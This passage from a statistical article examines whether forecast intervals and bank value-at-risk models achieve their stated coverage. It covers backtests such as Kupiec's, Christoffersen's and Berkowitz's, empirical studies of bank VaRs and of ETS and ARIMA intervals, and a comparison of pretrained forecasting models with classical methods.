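| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

The bank had to hold the larger of its latest ten-day VaR and the multiplier times its average ten-day VaR over the previous 60 days, plus a charge for credit risk. A bank in the red zone also had to improve its risk system.

An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average, but by the binomial formula it still leaves the green zone in about 11% of years. A model with a true exception rate of 3% stays green in 13% of years and reaches red in only 22%. In most years, a bank using that model has to hold somewhat more capital, but the model is not judged inaccurate. The rule also ignores overcoverage, since a bank with no exceptions gets the same capital multiplier as one with four.

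Regulators have since moved the capital calculation to expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed a given quantile. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (Gordy and McNeil, 2018) reports that approval of a bank's model still depends on VaR exceptions under the reform.

### Misses that come in clusters

A bank whose losses exceed its VaR on four consecutive days can stay in the green zone, because the Basel count ignores the order of misses. Order matters because a run of unexpected losses can exhaust a bank's capital before it has time to react. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) makes the same point about Kupiec's test and the Basel count, and notes that clusters are most dangerous in financial crises.

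Peter Christoffersen proposed a test for clusters in 1998. It sorts each day by whether the day before was a hit or a miss. Return to the forecaster with 250 intervals and 30 misses. There are 249 pairs of consecutive days, and suppose they divide as follows:

| | Hit today | Miss today | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit yesterday | 201 | 18 | 8.2% |
| Miss yesterday | 18 | 12 | 40.0% |
| All pairs | 219 | 30 | 12.0% |

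If misses were independent, the first two shares would be about equal. Here a miss is five times as likely after a miss as after a hit. The statistic compares the likelihood of the data with two separate probabilities against the likelihood with a single one:

$$LR_{ind} = 2\left[201\ln\frac{0.918}{0.880} + 18\ln\frac{0.082}{0.120} + 18\ln\frac{0.600}{0.880} + 12\ln\frac{0.400}{0.120}\right] \approx 18.4.$$

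The critical value is again 3.84, so the test rejects independence.

Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of the frequency and the order, which Christoffersen called conditional coverage. In this example the sum is about 37. The critical value rises to 5.99 because the joint test combines two restrictions.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose the forecaster had only 13 misses in 250 days, a coverage of 94.8%. Kupiec's statistic is 0.02, the lowest value possible with 250 days. But if 5 of the 13 misses came the day after another miss, the miss rate was 38% after a miss and 3.4% after a hit, and Christoffersen's statistic is 14.9. The intervals were too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones, and the two errors cancelled out in the average coverage.

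The coverage and independence tests can disagree in either direction. *Bayesian Modeling for Uncertainty Management in Financial Risk Forecasting and Compliance* (2025) tested one-day 5% VaR forecasts for the S&P 500 share index on 1,257 trading days from 2020 to 2024. All the models used only the index's own history. One that tracks a slowly moving level missed on 75 days, or 6.0%, which passes Kupiec's test with a statistic of 2.3. It failed the independence test (4.1) and the joint test (6.5). A second model, from the GARCH family, lets today's variance depend on yesterday's variance and surprise. Its misses were spread out enough to pass the independence test, but they occurred on 10.3% of days, about twice the intended 5%, for a Kupiec statistic of 58.5.

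Christoffersen's test compares only neighbouring days, so it can fail to detect misses that recur every third day or cluster loosely within a month. Dumitrescu and colleagues proposed splitting the sequence into blocks of, for example, 25 or 100 days and counting the misses in each. The counts should follow a binomial distribution. Too many blocks with no misses and a few with many show that misses cluster, whatever their pattern within a block.

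### Using the whole predicted distribution

Recording only hits and misses throws away most of the information in an outcome. A loss just inside the VaR and a large profit both count as hits. When a model states a whole distribution, the forecaster can also record where in that distribution the outcome fell. The probability integral transform (PIT) is the probability that the model gave to values at or below the outcome:

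$$u_t = \hat F_t(y_t),$$

where $\hat F_t$ is the predicted distribution function for day $t$ and $y_t$ the outcome. If the bakery's forecast is normal with a mean of 200 loaves and a standard deviation of 20, sales of 230 have a PIT value of 0.93. With a stated standard deviation of 10, the same sales have a PIT value of 0.999.

If the predicted distributions are correct, the PIT values of one-step forecasts are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so their histogram should be roughly flat. If the intervals are too narrow, too many outcomes fall in the tails of the predicted distribution, and the histogram is U-shaped. For normal errors and a spread-error ratio of 0.8, the lowest and highest tenths each hold about 15% of the values instead of 10%, and the middle tenths about 8%. If the intervals are too wide, the histogram has a hump in the middle. Biased point forecasts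 tilt the histogram to one side. For example, if the forecasts are too low by half a standard deviation, the top tenth holds about 22% of the values and the bottom tenth about 4%. Weather forecasters use a related plot for ensembles, the rank histogram.

Berkowitz (1998), in *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models*, a draft of work he published in 2001, turned the PIT into a formal test that works in small samples. He converted each PIT value to a normal scale with $z_t = \Phi^{-1}(u_t)$. For a correct model, the $z_t$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. He then fitted

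$$z_t - \mu = \rho\,(z_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

and used a likelihood ratio to test whether $\mu = 0$, $\rho = 0$ and the variance of $\varepsilon_t$ is 1, all at once. The critical value, for three restrictions, is 7.81. A non-zero $\mu$ indicates bias, a variance above 1 indicates intervals that are too narrow, and a non-zero $\rho$ indicates errors that persist from one day to the next.

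When a model forecasts normal distributions with a spread-error ratio of 0.8, the $z_t$ have a standard deviation of 1.25. In a sample of 100 days with exactly that standard deviation, no bias and no persistence, Berkowitz's statistic is about 11.6, a clear rejection. With the number of misses expected at this ratio, Kupiec's statistic is about 7.0 for nominal 95% intervals, which is also a rejection, but only 2.9 for a 1% VaR, which is not. The advantage of using every outcome instead of only counting misses grows as the interval reaches further into the tail.

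Berkowitz's test can reject a model for errors that a risk manager does not care about, such as those in the middle of the distribution or among large profits. Berkowitz therefore also offered a version that uses only the size of losses beyond the VaR. Gordy and McNeil generalised the idea with tests that let a regulator choose how much weight to give each part of the distribution. They could apply these tests to bank data because US banks have had to report the PIT value of every trading day since 2013.

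Gordy and McNeil also point to a weakness in using the persistence of $z_t$ to detect clusters. In a turbulent month, large losses alternate with large profits, so the PIT values $u_t$ jump between values near 0 and values near 1. Their ordinary autocorrelation can be close to zero even though the forecast variance is badly out of date. The transformation $|2u_t - 1|$ is large for outcomes at either extreme, so it makes the clustering visible.

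### Overlap, estimation error and several variables

The critical values above assume one forecast per period, a known model and a single target. Forecasters rarely have all of these.

Ten-day forecasts issued on Monday and Tuesday share nine of their ten days. One bad week can make both miss, along with several neighbouring forecasts, so misses cluster even when the forecasts are perfect. Independence tests then reject too often, and Kupiec's test overstates the amount of evidence in the record. *Standard and stressed value at risk forecasting using dynamic Bayesian networks* (2025) tested ten-day 1% VaR forecasts for the S&P 500 on 7,286 days from 1991 to 2020 and accepted any model with between 50 and 94 misses. But that period contains only about 728 separate ten-day stretches, and a perfect model's number of misses would vary more than this range allows. A common remedy is to split the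 forecasts into ten series, each using every tenth day, and test each series at a stricter significance level, which makes the tests valid but reduces their power.

A correct model can undercover when its coefficients are estimated, as the regression with 24 predictors did. A rejection may therefore mean only that the model had too little data, not that it left out something important. If a forecaster estimates the coefficients once and uses them for a year, the same estimation error also affects every day's forecast, so the misses are not independent.

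Testing a model on the data used to estimate it hides estimation error. *Modeling and Forecasting Tail Risk Spillovers* (Lacava, 2026) reports results of this kind for 5% VaR forecasts of 11 stocks in the Dow Jones index from 2008 to 2025. For models that used each stock's own past, losses exceeded the forecast on almost exactly 5% of days. As with quantile regression, this is weak evidence of coverage on new data.

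Lacava also added the tail risk of related stocks to these models as one extra covariate. In two of the three versions, the miss rate rose above 5% for nearly every stock, typically to between 6% and 14%, and in one case to 32%. In most of these fits, the covariate had the wrong sign, so higher risk in related stocks lowered the target stock's forecast risk. Lacava interprets this as misspecification. The fitting procedure may also have contributed by failing to find the best coefficients, since setting the new coefficient to zero would have restored the original model and its 5% miss rate. When he gave the spillover from related stocks its own component in the model, the rate returned to 5%. On new data, he compares the models using a combined score over 470 daily forecasts per stock. The score favours the component model for most stocks, but he does not report the coverage of those forecasts.

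With several targets, the forecaster must decide whether the stated probability applies to each one or to all of them together. If five variables are independent and each has a correct 95% interval, all five intervals contain their outcomes at once only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Joint coverage of 95% would require an interval of about 99% for each variable. Positive correlation between the errors brings the joint figure closer to 95%, so a multivariate model has to get the dependence right as well as the individual widths. Testing each variable separately does not check the dependence. It also produces more false alarms, since a 5% test should reject about five of every 100 correct models. *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting* (2026) proposes joint tests for this situation and applies them to value-at-risk (VaR) forecasts for the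 stocks of the S&P 100 index over 502 days.

Chen, Koike and Lin (2026), in *Modeling Joint Tail Risk and Dependence for Cryptocurrencies*, tested joint forecasts for Bitcoin and Ethereum. They forecast each currency's 1% VaR one day ahead on 2,039 days from January 2020 to July 2025, refitting each model on the previous 730 days. They also forecast the probability that both returns would fall below their VaR on the same day, which would happen about once in 10,000 days if the two were independent.

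Two of the models were multivariate forms of GARCH in which the correlation between the currencies changes over time. The version with normal errors predicted 9.1 joint misses, and 24 occurred. The version with heavier tails predicted 11.4, and 19 occurred. Applying Kupiec's formula with the average predicted probability gives statistics of about 16.9 and 4.2, so both fail the test, the second only narrowly. The normal version had at least 24 misses for each currency, when 20 would have been correct. Its error for each currency alone may therefore have been modest, but it underpredicted joint misses by a factor of more than two.

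Chen and colleagues linked the currencies in their own models with copulas, which join separate distributions into a joint one. They chose copulas that allow crashes to coincide, and the models' joint probabilities were well calibrated. The joint forecast is still much harder. Over 200 simulated data sets, one of these models had an average error of 9% to 10% when estimating each asset's VaR, and 36% when estimating the probability of a joint miss.

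Multivariate risk models can also overstate risk. *Time-varying Vine Copula model based on R-Vine structure* (2025) built VaR forecasts of regional liquidity risk by linking many series pair by pair. The VaRs at 90% and 95% nominal coverage failed Kupiec's test because they overstated the risk, while those at 99% and 99.5% passed.

### Large banks against a simple time series model

Banks' own risk models are multivariate on a much larger scale, combining tens of thousands of positions with several thousand interest rates, exchange rates and prices. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001; published in the Journal of Finance in 2002) compared such models with a forecast that ignored all this detail.

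Berkowitz and O'Brien obtained daily trading profits and losses, and the banks' one-day 1% VaRs, for six large US banks. The data run mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. They also fitted a time series model to each bank's total daily profit and loss, without using any information about the bank's holdings. The model predicts the mean from recent values and errors, and the variance with GARCH. They refitted it every day on the data available, but the first 165 days formed the initial estimation sample, so the model's predictions for those days are not true forecasts.

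The table shows how often losses exceeded each VaR. An accurate VaR would have had about six or seven exceptions at each bank. The average VaRs are in standard deviations of the bank's daily profit and loss.

| Bank | Days | Exceptions, bank's model | Exceptions, time series model | Average VaR, bank's model | Average VaR, time series model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 569 | 3 | 6 | 1.87 | 1.21 |
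| 2 | 581 | 6 | 6 | 1.74 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 585 | 3 | 13 | 4.41 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 573 | 0 | 4 | 5.22 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 746 | 1 | 12 | 5.62 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 586 | 3 | 2 | 1.72 | 2.40 |

Across the six banks, losses exceeded the banks' own VaRs on 0.4% of days and the time series VaRs on 1.2%. The banks' large models therefore overcovered, and bank 5 had significantly too few exceptions by Kupiec's test. The time series model was close to the expected 1% on average, but it had significantly too many exceptions at bank 3. Its VaRs were 18% to 74% lower at five of the six banks and would have required less capital.

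The banks' exceptions were few but large. Bank 3's VaR averaged 4.4 standard deviations, and its three exceptions exceeded the VaR by another 3.2 on average. Under a normal distribution, a loss even two standard deviations beyond a 1% VaR would practically never happen. The exceptions were also clustered, with 14 of the 16 falling between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed.

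Bank 2's average exception rate is misleading. The bank had 6 exceptions in 581 days, almost exactly 1%, and a Kupiec statistic of 0.007. But five of the six fell in those three months, and the independence test rejects independence with a statistic of 4.0. The joint statistic is also 4.0, below its critical value of 5.99, so a regulator who ran only the joint test would have accepted the model. The time series model had the same number of exceptions at this bank and no sign of clustering.

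The difference came from how fast the VaRs adjusted. From August to October 1998, the time series VaRs at four of the five banks with exceptions were 80% to 250% higher than in the previous three months, while the banks' own VaRs ranged from 20% lower to 30% higher. None of the banks' large models systematically tracked changes in the variances and covariances of its risk factors, and regulations required at least a year of market history, which slowed any response. The time series model solved only part of the problem, because its exceptions also clustered at banks 1 and 3.

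Berkowitz and O'Brien trace the excess width to practices that have little to do with statistics. Reported profits included fee income, which the VaRs left out. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit from its results, the average exception rate rose to about 1%, but the three widest VaRs remained far too wide. Regulations required some banks to add up separate VaRs for each trading unit, which ignores the chance that one unit's gains offset another's losses. Regulators also penalised banks for having too many exceptions but not for having too few.

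The comparison favours the time series model in one respect, because that model was fitted to reported profits, which include fee income and any smoothing of the accounts. The sample is also short and contains a single crisis, so tests of a 1% VaR have little power.

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, repeated the exercise with five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis that began in 2007. Over the whole period, the exception rates of all but one bank were statistically indistinguishable from 1%. But the exceptions were not independent at any bank, because almost all of them came during the crisis. The forecasts overcovered before June 2007, when the average VaR was roughly twice as large as it needed to be. During the crisis they undercovered badly, with losses exceeding the VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks,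 and on 5% and 10% at the other two.

A GARCH model of each bank's own profit and loss did better in both periods. Before the crisis its exception rate averaged 0.9%. During the crisis it had too many exceptions, though fewer than the banks' models, and its exceptions showed little clustering. Other studies mostly find that VaRs are too large in normal times. Tran, Gilder and Joseph conclude in *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis*, using seven banks' data for 2001 to 2014, that internal models tend to overstate VaR. Gordy and McNeil cite a study of Canadian banks that recorded two exceptions in 7,354 observations, when an accurate 1% VaR would have had about 74.

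O'Brien and Szerszen measured how well each VaR predicted the size of the next day's profit or loss, regardless of sign. Overall, the banks' VaRs predicted it better than the VaRs from the simple models, although the link disappeared at the two banks with the worst crisis records. Information about current positions helped distinguish riskier days from safer ones, but the banks' VaRs were still at the wrong level, first too high and then too low.

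## Forecasts made one series at a time: exponential smoothing and ARIMA

A model's prediction intervals can undercover even when it uses no related series, as those of Berkowitz and O'Brien's time series model did at one bank. A forecaster who blames related series for a multivariate model's undercoverage needs to know how much the intervals undercovered without those series. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA are the standard methods for forecasting a series from its own past, and researchers have checked their intervals against outcomes since the 1980s.

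### From weighted averages to intervals

Exponential smoothing forecasts with a weighted average of past values, in which older values count for less. The forecaster moves the previous forecast a fraction $\alpha$, called the smoothing parameter, of the way towards each new observation. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 and the bakery forecast 200 loaves but sold 220, the next forecast is 206. Larger versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern. The family is usually called ETS (error, trend, seasonality), and software for it fits many versions and keeps the one that fits best after a penalty for extra parameters.

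An autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) model forecasts from a weighted sum of past values and past forecast errors, often after replacing the series with its period-to-period changes. The model's order consists of three numbers: the number of past values, the number of times the series is replaced by its changes, and the number of past errors. An ARIMA(1,1,1) model, for example, predicts the next change from the latest change and the latest error.

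The two families overlap. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, notes that simple exponential smoothing gives the most accurate forecasts possible for an ARIMA(0,1,1) series. The usual intervals for both methods come from a formula for the variance of the forecast error. For simple exponential smoothing, the variance $h$ steps ahead is

$$\left[1+(h-1)\alpha^2\right]\sigma_e^2,$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the one-step error. If $\sigma_e$ is 20 loaves and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the interval is plus or minus 39 loaves for next Saturday and 55 for the Saturday twelve weeks away. Chatfield warns against a common shortcut that multiplies the one-step variance by $h$. The shortcut is correct only for a random walk, a series whose next value is the last value plus noise, and here it would give plus or minus 136 loaves.

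### Sources of error that the formula omits

The formula treats the model as correct and its parameters as known. Rob Hyndman, a statistician who co-wrote a widely used forecasting package for the programming language R, lists four sources of uncertainty in *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post on his blog Hyndsight:

1. the random error in each future value
2. the parameter estimates
3. the choice of model for the past data
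4. whether the process that produced the past data will continue

Intervals from time series models generally account only for the random error. Chatfield's list of reasons why intervals are too narrow includes the other three sources of uncertainty and adds two more. The errors may not be normal, perhaps because of outliers, and a multivariate model may need forecasts of its other variables.

Hyndman and three colleagues measured the combined effect in a 2002 paper by comparing intervals with data held back from fitting. Nominal 95% intervals from ETS models covered between 71% and 87% of the outcomes, which corresponds to spread-error ratios of about 0.54 to 0.77 by the coverage formula from the first section. The regression with 24 predictors and 80 observations covered 83%, so a model with one series and a few parameters can undercover just as badly.

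*Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (1987) found the same problem in 1,001 series from the first M-competition, a public forecasting contest. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the nominal share during fitting, but much higher in forecasting for the great majority of series, horizons and methods. Estimating a model's errors on the data used to fit it would produce this pattern, and so would a change in the series after the fit, so the comparison alone cannot separate the two causes.

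Simulating future paths from the fitted model does not fix the problem if the simulation uses the same fixed parameters. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) reports that simulated intervals for ETS and ARIMA were even narrower than those from formulas on data from the M3 competition.

### Estimating the parameters

Hyndman illustrates the effect of parameter estimates with a random walk that drifts by a constant amount each period. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average past change, and any error in it accumulates with every step ahead. After $m$ past changes, the variance of the error $h$ steps ahead is

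$$h\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{h}{m}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The usual formula leaves out $h/m$. Hyndman's example has 50 observations and forecasts up to 40 steps ahead. At one step the omission hardly matters. At 40 steps the correct variance is about $73\sigma^2$ instead of $40\sigma^2$, and a nominal 95% interval without the extra term covers only about 85%. In Hyndman's own R package, one function includes the term and another omits it, so two people who fit this model to the same data can get different intervals.

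No such exact formula exists for most time series models, so Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, measured the effect by simulation. They generated series from a Holt-Winters model, a form of exponential smoothing with a trend and a seasonal pattern, and fitted the same model to them. The fitted model therefore had the correct form and did not change over time. They compared the usual intervals, which treat the estimated parameters as the true values, with intervals from a Bayesian method that draws many plausible parameter values and simulates future paths from each.

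The table gives the coverage they found as a percentage of nominal coverage, averaged over 90%, 95% and 99% intervals. A perfectly calibrated method would score 100.

| Data | Observations | Usual intervals | Bayesian simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 16 | 68 | 89 |
| Quarterly | 36 | 83 | 91 |
| Quarterly | 72 | 92 | 95 |
| Monthly | 36 | 76 | 96 |
| Monthly | 72 | 90 | 95 |

Across all the quarterly series, the usual 95% intervals covered about 76% of the future values. Their score fell from 88 one quarter ahead to 78 eight quarters ahead. Adding outliers to the noise made little difference.

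Estimation error alone can therefore produce a coverage shortfall as large as the one Hyndman and colleagues found on real data, but mainly in short series. Chatfield judged that the effect of estimation error on coverage shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations, and that it is usually less important than uncertainty about the model. He made an exception for samples below about 50, especially with many parameters and long horizons.

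### Choosing a model

Analysts often try many models, keep the one that fits best, and then calculate intervals as if they had known the right model from the start. Chatfield calls this illogical, because by searching, they admit that they did not know it. The search also makes the fit to past data overstate forecast accuracy even more.

Chatfield describes an extreme case from a 1995 paper by David Draper. Ten econometric models used data up to 1980 to predict the 1990 oil price. Their forecasts and intervals often differed widely, and none of the intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the total forecast variance came from uncertainty about the future within the chosen model, which is the only part a standard interval includes. If the errors were normal and his total were right, a nominal 95% interval based on that 20% would contain the actual value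 about 62% of the time.

Whether to model a series or its changes matters especially at long horizons. Chatfield (1993), in *Calculating Interval Forecasts*, fitted two plausible models to the same data. One treated the series as returning to a fixed average, while the other modelled its changes and gave much wider intervals. The point forecasts were generally poor because the series rose sharply near the end, and Chatfield considered the wider intervals more realistic.

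Suppose a series is a random walk, but the forecaster fits a model in which 90% of any gap from the average remains after each step. When the latest value is at the average, both models give the same point forecast and equally wide intervals one step ahead. Ten steps ahead, the fitted model's variance is $4.6\sigma^2$ and the correct variance is $10\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the one-step variance, so the fitted model's nominal 95% interval covers 82%.

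Simulating series from a known ARIMA process isolates the effect of choosing the order. If the forecaster supplies the correct order, the intervals' coverage is only slightly below the nominal level. If software searches for the order, coverage falls noticeably further, and the shortfall grows with the horizon. The search also makes the point forecasts worse. In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) found that automatic search raised the average error by 10% to 14% compared with a model given the correct order, using series of 24 observations from three nonseasonal ARIMA processes.

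More flexible models leave more room for this kind of error. Chatfield and Julian Faraway fitted neural networks to monthly airline passenger numbers, a standard test series. The standard deviation of the one-step errors was typically about twice as large on new data as on the training data, and the ratio was larger for networks with more parameters. If training errors are half as large as errors on new data, a 95% interval built from them would cover only about 67% of new values.

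### Accuracy and coverage in the M4 competition

The M4 competition tested both point forecasts and prediction intervals. According to the organisers' page, MOFC's *M4 competition*, it ran from January to May 2018 and used 100,000 real series. Entrants could also submit 95% intervals. The organisers ranked these by the interval score, scaled so they could average it across series of different magnitudes, and reported how far each method's coverage was from 95%.

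*The M4 Competition* (2018), the organisers' summary, reports that the two most accurate methods also did remarkably well at getting the 95% intervals right. Slawek Smyl won the competition with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network. Its error was almost 10% lower than that of the organisers' benchmark, a combination of simpler methods. The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that the hybrid also had the most precise intervals. The runner-up combined seven statistical methods and one machine learning method, using weights set by a learning algorithm.

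These results rule out a general tradeoff between accuracy and coverage, but the contest also ranked the intervals, which gave entrants a reason to work on their width. Careful work on intervals was uncommon enough for an old method to do well. *Focused Bayesian Prediction* (2019) reports that the organisers' own ETS entry, which assumed normal errors, came fourth on the interval score.

Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods in M4 were combinations. Averaging forecasts is an easy way to improve accuracy, but it doesn't determine how wide the interval should be. Free Range Statistics' *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* compares ARIMA, ETS and their average on 756 quarterly series from M3. Two quarters ahead, ARIMA and ETS each had a scaled error of 0.75, and their average had 0.72. The average was also better than both eight quarters ahead. But intervals from both methods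 have poor coverage, so averaging their endpoints combines two intervals that are already too narrow. It also doesn't account for disagreement between the point forecasts, which is evidence of uncertainty about the model.

### A pretrained model against the classical methods

Pretrained models replace the search for a model with a single network already trained on many other series. Google released one, TimesFM-3, in August 2026. It has about 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points. It can use covariates, but Ebrahim and colleagues gave it one series at a time, so they compared it with ARIMA and exponential smoothing on equal terms.

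The simulation used 7,200 series generated from nine known processes, including ARIMA and ETS models, a sudden break in level, growth that levels off, and irregular demand with many zeros. Each series had 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations, which gave 36 scenarios across the nine processes, and each method forecast the next 12 values. TimesFM-3 does not produce quantiles below 10% or above 90%, so the widest interval that could be compared was the 80% one.

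Before producing any forecasts, Ebrahim and colleagues predicted that both TimesFM-3 and the classical methods would undercover. But TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered, on average, between 80% and 83% of outcomes at each series length. The classical methods undercovered with 24 observations but covered at least 80% with 96 or more.

The averages don't show the large errors in individual scenarios. TimesFM-3's coverage ranged from 58% to 92% across scenarios. Automatic ARIMA covered 79.4% over the whole design, almost exactly the nominal 80%, but its coverage in a typical scenario was 6.6 points away from 80%. The typical distance was 4.7 points for TimesFM-3 and 10.1 points for automatic ETS.

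#### After a break, intervals that are too wide

In one process, the level of the series jumped by ten standard deviations of the noise 70% of the way through the data. Each classical method's 80% intervals then covered between 96.6% and 99.9% of outcomes. The intervals were too wide because their width depends on the average squared error, the same average that makes intervals too narrow in other cases. In a series of 96 observations with a typical squared error of 1, the jump produces one squared error of about 100, which doubles the average. The stated standard deviation rises by about 43%, and the 80% interval covers 93% of outcomes. With 24 observations, the average rises fivefold and coverage is above 99%. Smoothing methods may also respond to the jump by choosing a larger $\alpha$, which widens the intervals further at longer horizons.

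After the break, TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide, covered 83% to 89% of actual values, and had the best interval score at every series length. Its advantage here was avoiding excess width, which a test for undercoverage alone would have missed.

A break can raise or lower coverage, depending on when it happens. If it falls in the data used for fitting, it raises the estimated variance, and the intervals are too wide until the old errors no longer affect the estimate. If the series jumps after the forecast is made, the variance estimate does not reflect the jump, and the intervals miss the actual values. The banks' VaRs were too wide before the 2007 crisis and too narrow during it.

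#### Longer horizons and real data

When Ebrahim and colleagues extended the forecasts to 48 steps, coverage fell for both kinds of method. TimesFM-3's coverage was 78.8% over the first 12 steps and 76.0% over the last 24, while automatic ARIMA's fell from 76.0% to 72.0%.

They then forecast the official 18-month test period for 1,000 monthly series from M4. The table shows some of the methods, with point error relative to a simple benchmark that scores 1. TiRex is another pretrained model, and Theta is the classical method that won M3. The seasonal naive method repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. The combination averages Theta, ETS and ARIMA.

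| Method | Point error | Coverage of 80% interval | Interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.855 | 80.1% | 4.40 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 | 76.1% | 4.54 |
| Combination | 0.868 | 78.9% | 4.76 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 | 77.9% | 4.91 |
| Automatic ETS | 0.900 | 78.4% | 4.98 |
| Theta | 0.926 | 72.3% | 5.36 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.161 | 78.0% | 6.56 |

TimesFM-3 had smaller point errors than the classical methods but lower coverage than all of them except Theta. The seasonal naive method had higher coverage, although its point errors were a third larger. So better point forecasts can come with worse coverage even without covariates. TimesFM-3's intervals still had better interval scores than the classical ones, because the benefit of their narrower width outweighed the penalty for the extra misses. TiRex had the best result in every column. Both pretrained models may have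 been trained on related data, and the real-data comparison cannot rule out an advantage from that.

Automatic ETS covered 78.4% here, 1.6 points short of the nominal 80%. Hyndman and colleagues reported coverage of 71% to 87% for 95% intervals, a shortfall of 8 to 24 points. The samples differ, so this does not show that ETS has improved. Ebrahim and colleagues used only series with at least 120 observations (median 281), which makes estimation error small. An 80% interval is also less sensitive to the shape of the tails than a 95% interval. Chatfield recommended 80% or 90% intervals for that reason, as a compromise between 95% intervals that miss too often and 50% intervals that few users would want.

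### What other series add

A multivariate model has all of these problems. It also has more coefficients to estimate with each added series, as in the VAR examples, so estimation error that is negligible for one long series can become large again.

The number of possible models grows much faster. Suppose a forecaster has six candidate covariates and can leave each one out or include it with one to four lags. That gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations before choosing any lags of the target itself. The best-fitting of so many models probably fits well partly by chance, and the usual prediction interval doesn't account for the search.

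A model with covariates also needs their future values. The bakery's multivariate model had an RMSE of 18 loaves, against 20 for the model based on past sales. Suppose the 18 was calculated with Saturday's temperature known, each degree changes sales by 4 loaves, and the temperature forecast has a standard error of 3 degrees. Errors in the temperature forecast then add a variance of 12² to the existing 18², and the RMSE rises to 21.6, worse than the simple model's. If the stated standard deviation stays at 18, the nominal 95% interval covers 90% of outcomes. Chatfield says multivariate forecasts are often no more accurate than single-series ones partly because they require forecasts of other variables.

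Finally, each covariate adds a relationship that can change. If the second branch closes or starts selling different bread, its sales may stop predicting the main bakery's, even though the main bakery's own pattern continues. But a covariate can also account for a change that a single-series model would miss, such as a fall in sales during a heatwave, and the intervals can then be narrower without losing coverage.

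Running a single-series model over the same dates helps separate these effects. If both models' 95% intervals cover 85% of outcomes, the extra series have probably not made coverage worse, and the forecaster should look first at problems the models share, such as a change in the target itself. If the single-series model covers 93% and the multivariate model still covers 85%, the more likely causes are the added coefficients, the selection of covariates, and the forecasts of their future values.

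## US growth, inflation and interest rates: vector autoregressions

Central banks often publish forecasts of growth, inflation and interest rates as fan charts, which surround a central path with bands of stated probability. A VAR can produce such bands for several variables at once. Clark's 2009 Federal Reserve working paper, *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility* (published in a journal in 2011), compared VARs with single-series models over the same dates. Most of the intervals from the standard versions of both were too wide, because the models had estimated the variance partly from an earlier, more volatile period. When the earlier period is calmer, the same method makes intervals too narrow.

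### A VAR with drifting variances

A Bayesian VAR combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes the coefficients considered plausible before using the data. In Clark's prior, each variable depends mainly on its own previous value, with a coefficient of 0.25 for GDP growth and 0.8 for the other variables. The prior pulls the remaining coefficients towards zero, more strongly at longer lags, which limits the overfitting that comes with many regressors per equation.

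His main model has five series: GDP growth, unemployment, inflation, the federal funds rate (the overnight interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers) and the change in a survey measure of long-run inflation expectations. Unemployment, inflation and the funds rate enter as deviations from slow-moving trends. A second prior pulls the long-run averages, or steady states, towards set values, such as growth of 3% a year. The equations are

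$$\Pi(L)(y_t-\Psi)=v_t,\qquad v_t=A^{-1}\Lambda_t^{1/2}\varepsilon_t,$$

$$\log\lambda_{i,t}=\log\lambda_{i,t-1}+\nu_{i,t}.$$

The vector $y_t$ contains the five series in quarter $t$, and $\Psi$ contains their steady states. $\Pi(L)$ subtracts the weighted past values, leaving the errors $v_t$. The shocks $\varepsilon_t$ are independent standard normal. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda_t$ contains the variances $\lambda_{i,t}$ of the scaled shocks, and the triangular matrix $A$ allows the errors of different variables to be correlated. In an ordinary VAR, $\Lambda_t$ is the same in every quarter. With stochastic volatility, the logarithm of each variance changes every quarter by a normally distributed random amount $\nu_{i,t}$. An increase of 0.2 in the logarithm raises the variance by 22% and the standard deviation by 11%.

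The model has to estimate the variances from the size of past errors. Once the correlations are removed, the log of a squared error equals $\log\lambda_{i,t}$ plus the log of a squared standard normal variable. This second term has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a single squared error can easily overstate or understate the variance by a factor of nine. A large error in one quarter is therefore weak evidence that the variance has risen, and the intervals widen fully only after several such quarters.

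Clark built each interval from 10,000 simulated futures. Each simulation draws coefficients and variances that are consistent with the data, lets the variances drift over the next eight quarters, and adds random shocks. The intervals therefore account for error in the estimated coefficients, which the usual single-series formulas leave out.

### Accuracy and coverage from 1985 to 2008

Statistical agencies revise GDP for years, so Clark gave the models only the data available at each forecast date and treated the second published estimate as the outcome. The forecasts run from the first quarter of 1985 to the third quarter of 2008, which gives 95 forecasts one quarter ahead. He estimated the VARs both on all the data since 1961 and on a rolling window of the latest 80 quarters. All the intervals have a nominal coverage of 70%.

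The table shows four of his models. Each cell lists the RMSE relative to the single-series model with constant variance (lower is better), followed by the coverage. Both VARs use the rolling window and the steady-state prior.

| | Single series, constant variance | Single series, stochastic volatility | VAR, constant variance | VAR, stochastic volatility |
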